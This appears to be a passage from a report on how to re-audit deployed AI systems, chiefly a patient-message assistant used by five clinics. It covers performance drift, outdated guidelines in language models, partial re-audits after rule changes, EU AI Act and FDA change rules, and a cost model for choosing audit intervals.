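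The five clinics are better placed because their software firm runs the fine-tuned model on a server it manages for them. The drafts won't change if the model's developer releases a new version or goes bankrupt. If a patient complains next year about a reply from this spring, the firm can load the same weights, prompts and leaflets and repeat the test, which Facchini could not do with the retired Google model.

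But the firm can still change the model without the clinics noticing. For the clinics, the firm is the outside company in Facchini's theory. Their contract should require the firm to announce every change to the weights, prompts, filters or leaflets, and to keep a working copy of the version the auditor examined.

Freezing a model also preserves its faults and delays improvements. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that newer groups of models scored higher on average, but models of the same age differed widely. It advises hospitals to consider freezing the version they use and testing any replacement on their own reports before switching. The clinics could do the same, testing replacements on a few hundred old messages.

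### How can an unchanged model get worse?

An audit result can become outdated even if nobody changes the software. In the earlier example, 4.9% of replies to patients on more than ten medicines contained a serious error, compared with 1.6% for other patients. If one message in ten comes from the first group, about 2% of all replies contain a serious error, or 39 out of 2,000 a month. Suppose the clinics then take on the residents of a nursing home, which raises that share to three in ten. The overall rate becomes 2.6%, or 52 replies a month, although the assistant is no worse for either group. The rates for the two groups are still correct, so an auditor who reports them separately gives the clinics a result that stays accurate for longer than a single overall rate.

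Staff can also change how they use the assistant. In the same example, nurses corrected 33 of the 69 dangerous drafts in the audit sample, so 36 reached patients. If nurses came to trust the drafts and corrected only a quarter of the 69, about 52 would reach patients.

Such effects have occurred in working hospital systems. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models, their decision thresholds or their intended use.

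The study measured ranking and calibration. The ranking score shows how well a system ranks patients who will have a bad outcome above those who won't (0.5 is chance). *Calibration* is how well the stated risks match what happens. If a system gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 should have the outcome. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the system's estimates are too extreme.

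| What the system predicts | Ranking score before use | Ranking score after month 6 | Calibration slope before use | Calibration slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

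In its first six months, the ward system's ranking score fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope had already dropped to 0.88. Someone who checked only the ranking score would have missed that doctors were acting on risk estimates that had become unreliable.

The decline was more closely associated with changes in the hospital's routines than with changes in its patients. Calibration was worse when more inputs were missing or data arrived late, for example when laboratory results were still pending. Patients' demographics were only weakly and inconsistently associated with calibration. The clinics' ten-medicine limit is a fault of the same kind, and a software update to their record system could introduce another without anyone thinking of it as a change to the assistant.

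Kopanitsa's study covers one organisation and can't prove what caused the decline. Some of the decline may even be a result of the warnings working. If a warning leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the records will show a high predicted risk and no bad outcome, which looks like a false alarm.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, found similar effects in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They simulated using a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. When one hospital began ordering fewer BNP tests, which help diagnose heart failure, the model's ranking score for patients with nervous system diseases fell by 0.26. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, the team found no shift in the data. Staff can't always tell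 in advance which changes in routine will affect a model.

How quickly a model's performance declines also depends on how its developers trained it. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) reports that a clinical model trained on a single year of data lost 11.5% of its performance within two years at Duke, a US health system, while one trained with a method designed to withstand drift lost 2.6%.

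All of these are prediction models built for one task, and a language model may degrade differently. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* argues that single-task models will always degrade as patients and outcomes come to differ from the training data, and that language models need monitoring based on their general capabilities instead. The clinics' assistant is somewhere in between because it is a general model fine-tuned on one kind of message.

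### Does a result from one site hold at another?

Tests at a second hospital give some idea of how fine-tuned language models perform on unfamiliar records, although a change of hospital is not the same as the passage of time at one hospital. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* fine-tuned models to find psychiatric concepts in Spanish-language records, then tested them on records from another site. It measured accuracy by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false concepts. Qwen2.5-7B, which is close in size to the clinics' model, lost 0.16 points, or about 20% of its score, mostly because it missed more concepts. The much larger Mixtral-8x7B lost only 0.02.

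A 24-billion-parameter model held up fairly well on records from farther away. In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, the model learned to identify patients' other illnesses from records in Bern. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 there to 0.88 on a public collection of US hospital notes.

A small model can also perform well at a hospital it wasn't trained on, so size alone doesn't determine whether a result transfers. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to predict which patients would return to hospital. On records from a Boston hospital, the version trained in New York outperformed the one trained on the Boston data by 2.5%, probably because it had more examples to learn from. None of these models drafted replies to patients, so the clinics can conclude only that a good result elsewhere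 may not hold for their own messages.

A single-task model can lose all its predictive ability on data from a new source. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* tested an intensive-care model that predicts death. The model scored 0.942 on the database it was developed on, 0.868 and 0.834 on two others, and 0.489 on one from Amsterdam, which is no better than guessing.

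In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that such differences should be expected because patients and methods of measurement vary between places and change over time. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that each hospital should test a model on its own data before using it and repeat the test regularly. The model could first run in silent mode, in which staff compare its output with what happens to patients but do not act on it. A local test can also show how a hospital's own staff respond to the model, which a test on another hospital's records cannot.

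Youssef and colleagues make a strong case for testing locally, but their two-page letter doesn't measure whether repeated tests prevent harm or what they cost. The five clinics would have to pay for another 55 hours of the pharmacist's grading each time they repeated the audit, so the interval matters a great deal to them.

Youssef and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning the model on data from the silent phase. This could make it fit local patients better, but the auditor would have to repeat the behavioural tests. If the clinics' firm fine-tuned a separate assistant for every customer, the customers would also lose the savings from a shared audit, because no two would be using the same model.

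## What must be re-audited when the rules of the field change?

When a rule of the field changes, the auditor has to retest every behaviour that depends on that rule and a sample of the others, even if the software has not changed. The change may come from a revised clinical guideline, a statute, a court ruling or the withdrawal of a drug.

Suppose the clinics' old guideline let patients on warfarin take paracetamol every day for a week without an extra blood test, and a revision now requires the test. The revision reverses the right answer in 12 of the auditor's 400 test cases. At the last audit, the assistant got 380 cases right, including those 12. It still gives the old answer to all 12, so it now gets 368 right. Its score falls only from 95% to 92%, but it fails every case that the revision affects.

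A practice manager who sees only the total might attribute the drop to chance. A spot check could also miss the problem, since a random sample of 40 cases has a 28% chance of containing none of the 12 affected cases. If nobody corrects the answer key, the outdated assistant will still score 95%, and updating it would lower its score by three points. The nurses may not catch the error because they also learned the old rule.

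### Do models follow superseded guidance?

Language models often give outdated guidance, especially when they answer from memory. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared successive editions of clinical guidelines and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences. Each question offered the new guidance, the old guidance, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the new guidance 71% of the time and the old guidance 15% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as the clinics' model, the figures were 55% and 25%.

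Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidance appears less often in training text. The clinics therefore can't assume that a model has learned a revision just because its developer trained it afterwards.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) reports a higher figure. It tested eight models on 512 medical questions on which systematic reviews had changed their verdict, and the models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. But the models chose from only three verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information), so random guessing would produce the outdated one about a third of the time. The explanations, which often cited old reviews, are better evidence that the models had memorised superseded findings.

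Legal models have the same weakness. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested 115 questions about German provisions amended after two models' training data ended. In one, a tenant objects by email to a notice of termination in February 2025. The objection is valid, but before January 2025 it would have needed a signed letter. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases and gave fully correct reasoning in none. Since many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, 40% is no better than guessing. The new rules weren't in the model's training data, and the prompt told it to decline to answer if it lacked information, but it never did.

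Models can also misapply an amendment that is years old. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots in early 2026 on 60 cases in Indian contract law. On basic topics such as offer and acceptance, the chatbots were right 80% to 100% of the time. On the ten cases about a 2018 amendment and related rulings, accuracy was 50% to 70%. Meta AI, the weakest, rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. Ten cases are too few for precise figures, and the prompt demanded a definite verdict, which may have inflated the confidence ratings. But an outdated answer may still sound confident to a nurse or lawyer.

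### Is it enough to give the model the new rule?

GPT-4 followed a new guideline much more closely when it was given the text. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on five written cases for which the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 hepatitis B guidelines give different advice. One patient had a viral level of 3,000 units, above the new treatment threshold of 2,000 but far below the old one of 20,000. The team collected GPT-4's answers days after the new guideline appeared, and seven physicians judged them. Agreement with the new guideline rose from 51% to 91% when the model received the document.

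In the German study, a retrieval system that admitted only provisions in force on the date of the case raised correct outcomes to between 83% and 87%. With ordinary web search, ChatGPT-5.1 got 47% of outcomes right and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 63%. Even with the right provisions, only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning.

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions from successive guidelines. They gave the models the old recommendation and the evidence from the new guideline, then asked for an updated recommendation.

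| Share of answers that | GPT-5.6 Sol (best) | Llama-3.1-8B (weakest) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected the change | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Were clinically correct | 91.6% | 74.0% |
| Included every important part of the change | 77.9% | 50.7% |

An incomplete answer isn't always dangerous. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a smaller model and found 144 incomplete, 61 of which they judged clinically wrong. GPT-5 extracted the revisions and graded most of the answers, so the percentages are approximate, although the clinicians largely agreed with its grades.

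An instruction to put the new evidence first reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content only from 5.9% to 4.3%, and hardly changed how many were complete. In tests by Guan and colleagues, one search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance by 5.6 points, while another lowered it by about three. In one failure, the tool had found the right guideline along with other documents that may have contradicted it. The clinics' firm should therefore remove the old leaflet from its library when it adds the new one.

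Fine-tuning a model on a new rule doesn't guarantee that it will apply the rule correctly. *FineTuneBench* (2024) reports that OpenAI's models answered only 40% of clinical cases correctly after fine-tuning on updated medical guidance. Replacing old knowledge was harder on average than adding new knowledge.

### A dated register of requirements

To retest only what a change affects, the auditor needs to know which parts of the application depend on which rule. *Alignment Studio*, a design from IBM by Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues (2024), makes this connection for a company chatbot. It starts from IBM's 46-page business conduct guidelines, which contain 306 enforceable policies. A component called Framers turns these policies into training examples and scenarios that comply with a policy, violate it or need more information. In an example for the policy on confidential information, an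 employee politely declines to discuss a deal with a friend. A second component, Instructors, then fine-tunes the model, and a third, Auditors, tests it, partly by comparing its answers with those of a model that was not trained on the policies.

If IBM changed one policy, an auditor could find the scenarios that belong to it. But the article demonstrates the design with a few sample answers and does not report how often the chatbot followed the policies. Its example also uses a single edition of the guidelines, so it doesn't address which edition applies.

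A more recent legal study, *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), built 1,670 test questions from Thai court decisions and stored the law both as it stood on the day of each decision and as it stands today. It then gave 13 models the correct section in one version or the other. Models given today's text scored 0.45 points lower on a ten-point scale where the rule had changed, but no lower where only the wording had changed. This drop would not show up in a score that checked only which sections a model cited, because an amended section usually keeps its number.

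For the same reason, the clinics' register must record the edition and date of each rule. An entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Extra blood test for patients on warfarin who take paracetamol daily for a week |
| Source | Anticoagulation guideline, 2027 edition, section 4 |
| In force from | 1 March 2027 |
| Replaces | 2024 edition: no extra test |
| Training data | 31 question-and-answer pairs |
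| Documents | Two leaflets |
| Prompts and filters | The standing instruction on pain relief |
| Test cases | 12 of 400 |
| Person responsible | The firm's pharmacist |

People have to record these links because the model can't reliably supply them. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), GPT-5 identified the title of the source guideline for only 30% of 32,155 recommendations.

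Old entries should stay in the register. A lawyer's assistant needs them to answer questions about past events. In one of the German cases, a police officer ordered a blood sample in March 2017 without asking an available judge. This was unlawful then but would have been lawful from that August. The clinics' assistant should nearly always apply the current rule, but an auditor grading a reply from February has to use the guideline that applied then.

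### How does a partial re-audit work?

When the revised guideline appears, the work could proceed as follows.

1. The firm's pharmacist enters the new rule and its starting date. From that date, the firm blocks drafts on the subject, and nurses who know the new rule answer those messages themselves.
2. An expert in the field decides whether the rule has changed or only its wording. If only the wording has changed, correcting the reference is usually enough.
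3. The expert follows the links in the register, rewrites the affected test cases, and lists the leaflets, prompts and training examples that need correction.
4. The auditor runs the rewritten cases on the existing assistant to find out whether it already follows the new rule.
5. If it doesn't, the firm repairs it. The auditor then reruns the rewritten cases and a sample of the others.
6. The auditor records the version tested, the results and any restriction that remains, with a date for reviewing it.

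The block needs its own test, because a filter that looks for "paracetamol" will miss a patient who writes "Panadol" or misspells either word. If the block starts late, the clinics will also need to contact patients who have already received the old advice. If 1% of the clinics' 2,000 monthly replies concern this question and nobody notices the revision for three weeks, that may be about 14 patients.

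When a rule is entirely new, links to existing test cases don't help, and the expert has to write cases from scratch. Such additions made up nearly a third of the revisions that Zeng and colleagues collected. A withdrawn drug calls for a wider search because its name may appear in leaflets and training examples about many conditions. Zeng and colleagues did not test drug withdrawals or safety notices, so their figures may not apply to these changes.

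Twelve cases are enough to expose the fault but too few to show that the firm has fixed it. If the repaired assistant gets all 12 right, the 95% upper limit for its failure rate on this rule is still 22%. If it also gets another 48 right, for 60 in all, the limit drops to about 5%. As with the test kit, the auditor should withhold some of these cases from the firm.

The auditor reruns a sample of the other cases because fixing some answers can make others worse. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, updated a small model with new cancer guidelines. Before the update, the model scored 0.247 on a general test of clinical conversations. Two retrieval methods lowered the score to 0.177 and 0.195, and two methods that edit specific knowledge lowered it to about 0.09. The best form of fine-tuning raised it slightly,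 to 0.263.

At the clinics, 388 cases remain after the 12. If the repair breaks ten of them, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor should compare each answer with the earlier one, because a case that was right before and is wrong now suggests that the repair broke it. The auditor should also rerun all the other warfarin cases, since the repair is most likely to break those. If the firm fine-tunes the model again, the auditor has to repeat all the behavioural tests.

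Grading 160 answers at three minutes each takes a pharmacist eight hours. Writing or rewriting 60 cases at ten minutes each takes another ten hours. At €60 an hour, the re-audit costs €1,080, or about €110 for each of the ten groups of practices that share the assistant.

### Who should watch for changes?

The software firm should watch national guidelines, laws and drug alerts, because one person can read them for every customer. The clinics should watch local rules, such as their region's list of preferred medicines, which the firm may never see. The contract should name a person on each side and say how quickly they must report a change. The outside reviewer can check this arrangement with little effort by picking ten drug alerts from the past year and looking up when each one reached the register.

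How often to check a source depends on how often it changes. According to Huang and colleagues, the main US guideline on non-small-cell lung cancer goes through four to six versions a year, while the one on liver cancer has one to three updates. When they checked MedGUIDE, a set of test questions from 2025, against the latest versions, the answer key was still correct for 92.2% of the liver cancer questions but only 43.8% of the lung cancer ones. Every updated model scored lower than the original on the lung cancer questions, as a corrected assistant would if the clinics kept their old answer key.

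Some rule changes are hard to anticipate. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes a German-language lymphoma guideline whose revision began in February 2024 and was published in October 2025. All drafts were confidential until then, so outsiders could follow the published trials and drug approvals but couldn't know what the committee would decide. Anyone monitoring such a guideline therefore needs to be ready to act on the day it is published.

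Court rulings need a lawyer's attention, because a ruling can change what a statute requires without changing its text. Software can't yet be trusted to notice such changes on its own. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested models on 236 pairs of US cases in which one decision overruled another, and the models did much worse on older cases than on modern ones.

### Can a small firm maintain a register?

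A small firm probably can't register every rule that touches its product. If the clinics' guidelines contained as many rules as IBM's conduct guidelines, reviewing each for five minutes would take more than 25 hours. The firm could start with the few dozen rules whose violation could put someone in hospital and add others when complaints or near misses reveal them. An association of practices could maintain one register for several products, since the rule about warfarin and paracetamol is the same whichever assistant drafts the reply. A firm that can't track even the rules that are most dangerous to break should not sell an assistant that gives advice on what they cover.

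Language models can draft entries and test cases, but an expert has to check them. Prior and colleagues had a model generate 697 legal questions, and their experts accepted only 312. They rejected some because the amendment was editorial or the answer was the same under both versions of the law, and others because they contained legal errors. Specialists' own test sets also go out of date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 2.3% of the citations in part of their previous benchmark were outdated after two years.

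### What if a requirement resists testing?

Many requirements have no simple right answer. In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) turned all 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on preventive care, into questions. The panel had found insufficient evidence for 58 of them and left another eight to professional judgement and the patient's wishes. The best model's agreement with the panel rose from 67% in 2025 to 88% in 2026, and most disagreements arose because models avoided a definite recommendation. Although that caution is right when the evidence is insufficient, it is a mistake when the panel clearly recommends a test.

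An auditor can still test such requirements by grading how a reply handles the uncertainty. If the evidence is insufficient, the reply should say so and not recommend the treatment. Changes in the strength of a recommendation, such as from "should" to "may", need the same care. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, a small model kept outdated content in 10.7% of its answers when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, compared with 3.0% when the recommendation was new.

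Sometimes the answer is still unsettled in the field. In 2022, India's Supreme Court held that the 2018 contract-law amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, but in 2024 it recalled that judgment. A register for a legal assistant should mark the point as unsettled, and the test should check whether the assistant tells the user that.

For a requirement such as "explain the risk in terms the patient understands", two pharmacists could grade the same replies separately and report how often they disagree. If they disagree on a third of the replies, the auditor shouldn't report a pass rate for that requirement. The register should mark the requirement as untested, so that the medical director can decide whether nurses should write those replies themselves.

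## Should audits be repeated by the calendar, after changes, or on warning signs?

Deployers need all three triggers, because each misses faults that another would catch. The five clinics could run a cheap automated test of the assistant every month, re-audit the affected parts after each change, and pay for a full outside audit at least once a year. The best intervals depend on what an audit costs, how often harmful changes occur and how much damage they do before someone finds them.

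### What does each rule miss?

| Trigger | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed interval, such as a year | Any fault the audit can detect, even if nobody recorded a change | Faults that appear soon after an audit, which can do harm for almost a year |
| A change to the system | Faults from a new model, prompt or filter | Changes outside the software, and changes nobody reports |
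| A warning sign from monitoring | Harm with an unknown cause | Rare harm, and harm that the monitored figures don't measure |

A fixed interval is easy to enforce. New York City, for example, requires yearly audits of hiring tools, so anyone who finds an employer's audit can see whether it is out of date. But scheduled audits may not coincide with changes to the application. If the clinics' software firm replaces the base model a month after an audit, the clinics will rely for eleven months on results for a model they no longer use. In a year when little changes, they may pay for an audit that finds nothing new.

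Auditing after changes focuses the work where new faults are likely, but someone has to notice the change. If the clinics take on a nursing home's residents, or nurses begin to trust the drafts too much, the firm's change log won't show it. A hosted model can also change while keeping the same name, as GPT-4.1 probably did between Facchini's audits.

Monitoring can reveal harm even when nobody knows the cause, but a small deployer has few events to count. Suppose staff and patients report an average of two serious errors a month, and a fault doubles that to four. Monthly totals vary by chance, so the clinics must decide how many reports in a month should set off an alarm. The options below assume that reports arrive independently of each other.

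| Reports in a month that set off the alarm | False alarms when nothing has changed | Average time to notice the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | One every 7 months | 1.8 months |
| 6 or more | One every 60 months | 4.7 months |

With the stricter threshold, the clinics would almost never investigate without cause, but they would take nearly five months to notice that the danger had doubled. Neither threshold helps with errors that nobody recognises. For example, a patient who bleeds after taking ibuprofen may never connect the bleeding with the reply she received.

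### When does EU law require a new assessment?

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current deployer. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

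The provider's new assessment may resemble a partial re-audit. Schnurr points to the Commission's "Blue Guide" on EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected.

Article 43(4) also says that changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The clinics' assistant doesn't learn by itself, because its weights stay fixed until the firm retrains it. The firm would instead rely on the definition of a substantial modification, which excludes foreseen and planned changes to any system. A sentence such as "we may improve the model from time to time" would hardly be enough to show that a change was planned. Schnurr notes that even planned learning must stay within the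 limits set in the risk assessment, since changes beyond them could create new risks.

Who decides whether a change is substantial depends on who assessed the system. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, which applies to some biometric systems, requires the provider to tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. The annex sets no interval for the periodic audits that the notified body must carry out. The maker of a recruiting tool normally assesses its own product, so it is also the first to decide whether a change is substantial. An authority may disagree, but only if it learns of the change.

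The European Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, but its *Article 96* sets no deadline for them. Guidelines on how the Act fits with product-safety laws are due by 1 August 2027. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's list of guidelines planned for 2026. The guidelines on substantial modification are on that list, but they do not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

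In the meantime, providers can use other guidance. A conformity assessment guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) covers substantial modification, but it isn't binding and predates the 2026 amendments. For medical devices, Schnurr recommends learning from an existing EU guide that gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes and a flowchart for telling them apart. He also sees a useful method in draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The method is to check whether an update creates new risks or makes known ones more likely or more serious. The final version of that guidance is now available, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

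From 2 December 2027, deployers that must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights will also have to update the assessment, but only when they themselves judge that a change has made part of it out of date. For example, a public employer might have to update its assessment if it began using a recruiting tool for a new group of applicants. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

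### Four changes that test the rule

Schnurr's cases show that the legal definition can be hard to apply. Three are variants of his earlier example of the retailer that buys software to rank job applicants.

In the first case, the retailer's HR department periodically retrains the software on the latest twelve months of applications. This may make the software less accurate for some groups, even though it looks like maintenance because the data are of the same kind as before. If the vendor planned the retraining in the original assessment and set limits on its effects, the change is probably not substantial. If nobody planned it and the retrained software no longer meets the accuracy requirements for older applicants, the change is probably substantial, and the retailer would become the provider. The retailer should therefore find out what the original assessment covers before retraining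 the software.

In the second case, the HR department changes how the software weights its criteria and lowers the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the effect on applicants can be large. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply. With a cut-off of 80 points, 20 men and 20 women reach the shortlist, so the impact ratio for women is 1.0. If the cut-off drops to 70 points, 80 men and 50 women reach it, and the ratio falls to 0.63.

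The vendor can argue that it foresaw this change because it built the setting into the software, but that argument is persuasive only if the vendor also tested the settings it allows. If only the cut-off changes, an auditor who has the applicants' scores can calculate the ratio for every possible cut-off in a few minutes. The retailer doesn't need a new audit each time it moves the cut-off within a range the auditor has already examined. Changing the weights alters the scores, so the auditor would have to recalculate them before calculating the ratios.

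In the third case, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer one, and accuracy changes significantly. According to Schnurr, whether this change is substantial depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. A vendor probably couldn't fully anticipate the behaviour of a model that didn't exist yet, but it could commit in advance to a set of tests and pass marks, and keep the old model if the new one fails. An auditor should rerun all the behavioural tests whether or not the change is legally substantial.

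The fourth case is a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses. System C monitors ward patients for deterioration, with a more sensitive alarm for those System A rates as high-risk. System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds. System A's vendor then releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients.

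Suppose System A used to rate 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now rates 150 that way. At least 50 of every 1,000 patients will then get a less sensitive alarm from System C than before. Many of them may never have needed the more sensitive alarm, but System C's vendor validated its alarms with the old ratings, so System C may now miss more deteriorations. Judged separately, the update to System A is probably not a substantial modification, and System C hasn't been modified at all.

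Schnurr leaves open who should be responsible for such a change. The hospital is best placed to test it, because each vendor may know only its own product. It could run the records of several hundred past patients through both versions of System A, pass the results to System C, and count how many deteriorations System C would flag too late. The vendor would have to announce the update beforehand and let the hospital keep the old version until the test is finished.

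Small changes can also add up. Suppose the clinics' assistant makes serious errors in 2.0% of replies, and each of six updates raises the rate by 0.4 percentage points. The rate is then 4.4%, more than twice the original, although no single update looked alarming. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodically reassessing whether many minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, while taking account of the extra burden. The firm can apply the same idea with little extra work by comparing each new version with both the version it replaces and the last one an auditor examined.

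### Can a developer get its changes approved in advance?

In the United States, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan*. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that once the FDA has authorised a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one. Other changes may still need a new application. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

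Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, written when the FDA published an earlier version of its guidance in December 2024, lists three parts of a plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. If the clinics' firm sold its assistant as a medical device in the United States, its plan might include the following.

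| Part of the plan | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain every three months on new answers from pharmacists, with the same base model and the same purpose |
| Method | Run 400 established test cases and 200 new ones, and have a pharmacist grade the drafts |
| Condition for release | No new errors on the warfarin cases, and no significant rise in serious errors for patients on more than ten medicines |
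| Impact assessment | Training on more answers about common drugs may make answers about rare ones worse, so the new cases include rare drugs |

Under such a plan, the firm could correct a weakness within weeks. The plan would not cover a different base model or a version that sends replies without a nurse's review.

The FDA reviews the plan in advance, but the firm tests each new version itself, so the plan needs to define a pass precisely. "No significant rise" is a weak condition if the sample is small. If the two versions answer different messages, a pharmacist would have to grade about 6,700 drafts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the rate of serious errors from 4% to 5%. A plan should state the sample size and the smallest increase that the test could reliably detect.

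US bank supervisors have long expected models to be reviewed both on a schedule and after changes. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) advised banks to validate a model before use, monitor it afterwards and validate material changes. They also expected banks to review each model at least once a year and decide whether its existing validation was still sufficient. In October 2025, the OCC told community banks that they didn't have to validate their models every year and that the frequency should suit the risk.

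The yearly review would be useful for the clinics because it costs far less than an audit. An outside reviewer could read the change log, the complaints and the monthly test results in a day and say whether a full audit should come early. But the bank guidance concerns quantitative models, and a credit model's forecasts are much easier to check against later events than a drafted reply about warfarin.

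### How long should the interval be?

A simple model shows how the cost of auditing can be balanced against the harm from faults that nobody has found. Let C be the cost of an audit and T the time between audits in years. The yearly cost of auditing is then C/T. Suppose that harmful changes occur at random, r times a year on average, and that each causes harm worth h per year until an audit finds it. A fault is equally likely to appear at any point between two audits, so it lasts T/2 on average and does harm worth hT/2. The total yearly cost is

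C/T + rhT/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where a small change in T makes no difference to it, which means that −C/T² + rh/2 = 0. Solving for T gives

T = √(2C/(rh)).

Suppose a full outside audit costs €30,000 and the clinics experience one harmful change every two years, so r = 0.5. To estimate the harm, h, consider the ten-medicine limit in the clinics' record system. If the limit caused the whole rise in dangerous replies from 2.0% to 4.9% among patients on more than ten medicines, it added about 70 such replies a year. Most would injure nobody, but a few could be catastrophic. If the average harm per dangerous reply is €3,400, h is about €240,000 a year. The best interval is then √0.5 years, or about 8.5 months.

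| Time between audits | Cost of audits per year | Expected harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | €120,000 | €15,000 | €135,000 |
| 8.5 months | €42,425 | €42,425 | €84,850 |
| 12 months | €30,000 | €60,000 | €90,000 |
| 24 months | €15,000 | €120,000 | €135,000 |

Auditing yearly costs only 6% more than auditing at the best interval, so the clinics don't need exact figures. Because the formula takes a square root, overestimating harm by a factor of two shortens the interval by only about 30%. For an automated check that costs €500, the formula gives an interval of about 33 days.

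Three assumptions matter a great deal. One is that every audit finds the fault. If each audit independently has only a 50% chance of finding it, a fault lasts 1.5 intervals on average instead of half an interval, and the best interval for the €30,000 audit drops from 8.5 months to 4.9. If the audit can't detect a certain kind of fault at all, repeating it more often adds cost without finding that fault.

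The formula also assumes r × T is small, so two faults rarely occur between audits. If a second fault adds no further harm while the first is still present, the formula overstates the harm. Here r × T is 0.35 and the overstatement is about 12%, which hardly affects the result. The overstatement would be much larger for an application that breaks every month, but the clinics should stop using such an application anyway.

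The last assumption is that harm has a price. Many people will object to valuing a patient's death in euros, and the clinics don't have to. They can instead decide how many dangerous replies they are willing to let pass undetected and choose the interval accordingly. The cheapest interval also depends on whose losses are counted. If the clinics would bear only a tenth of the harm, through complaints and compensation, the cheapest interval for them is 27 months. Patients would suffer most of the extra harm, which is a good reason for a regulator or a contract to set a maximum interval instead of leaving it to whoever pays for the audit.

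### A combined schedule

The formula suggests running cheap checks often and full audits less often. Suppose the €500 check can detect three-quarters of the harmful changes and only a full audit can detect the others. Changes that only a full audit can detect occur once every eight years on average, so the best interval between full audits doubles to 17 months. The best interval between cheap checks is about 38 days. Using both costs about €52,000 a year, including the expected harm, compared with €85,000 for full audits alone.

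The estimate that the cheap check detects three-quarters of the faults is uncertain, and this is the best argument for setting a maximum interval between full audits. If the estimate is right, a full audit every 12 months instead of every 17 costs the clinics about €2,600 more a year. If the check detects only one fault in four, the yearly audit saves them almost €10,000 a year. One year is therefore a sensible limit in this example. It is also reasonable for the shared audit at €8,300, where the best interval is about nine months and waiting a full year costs only €1,000 more.

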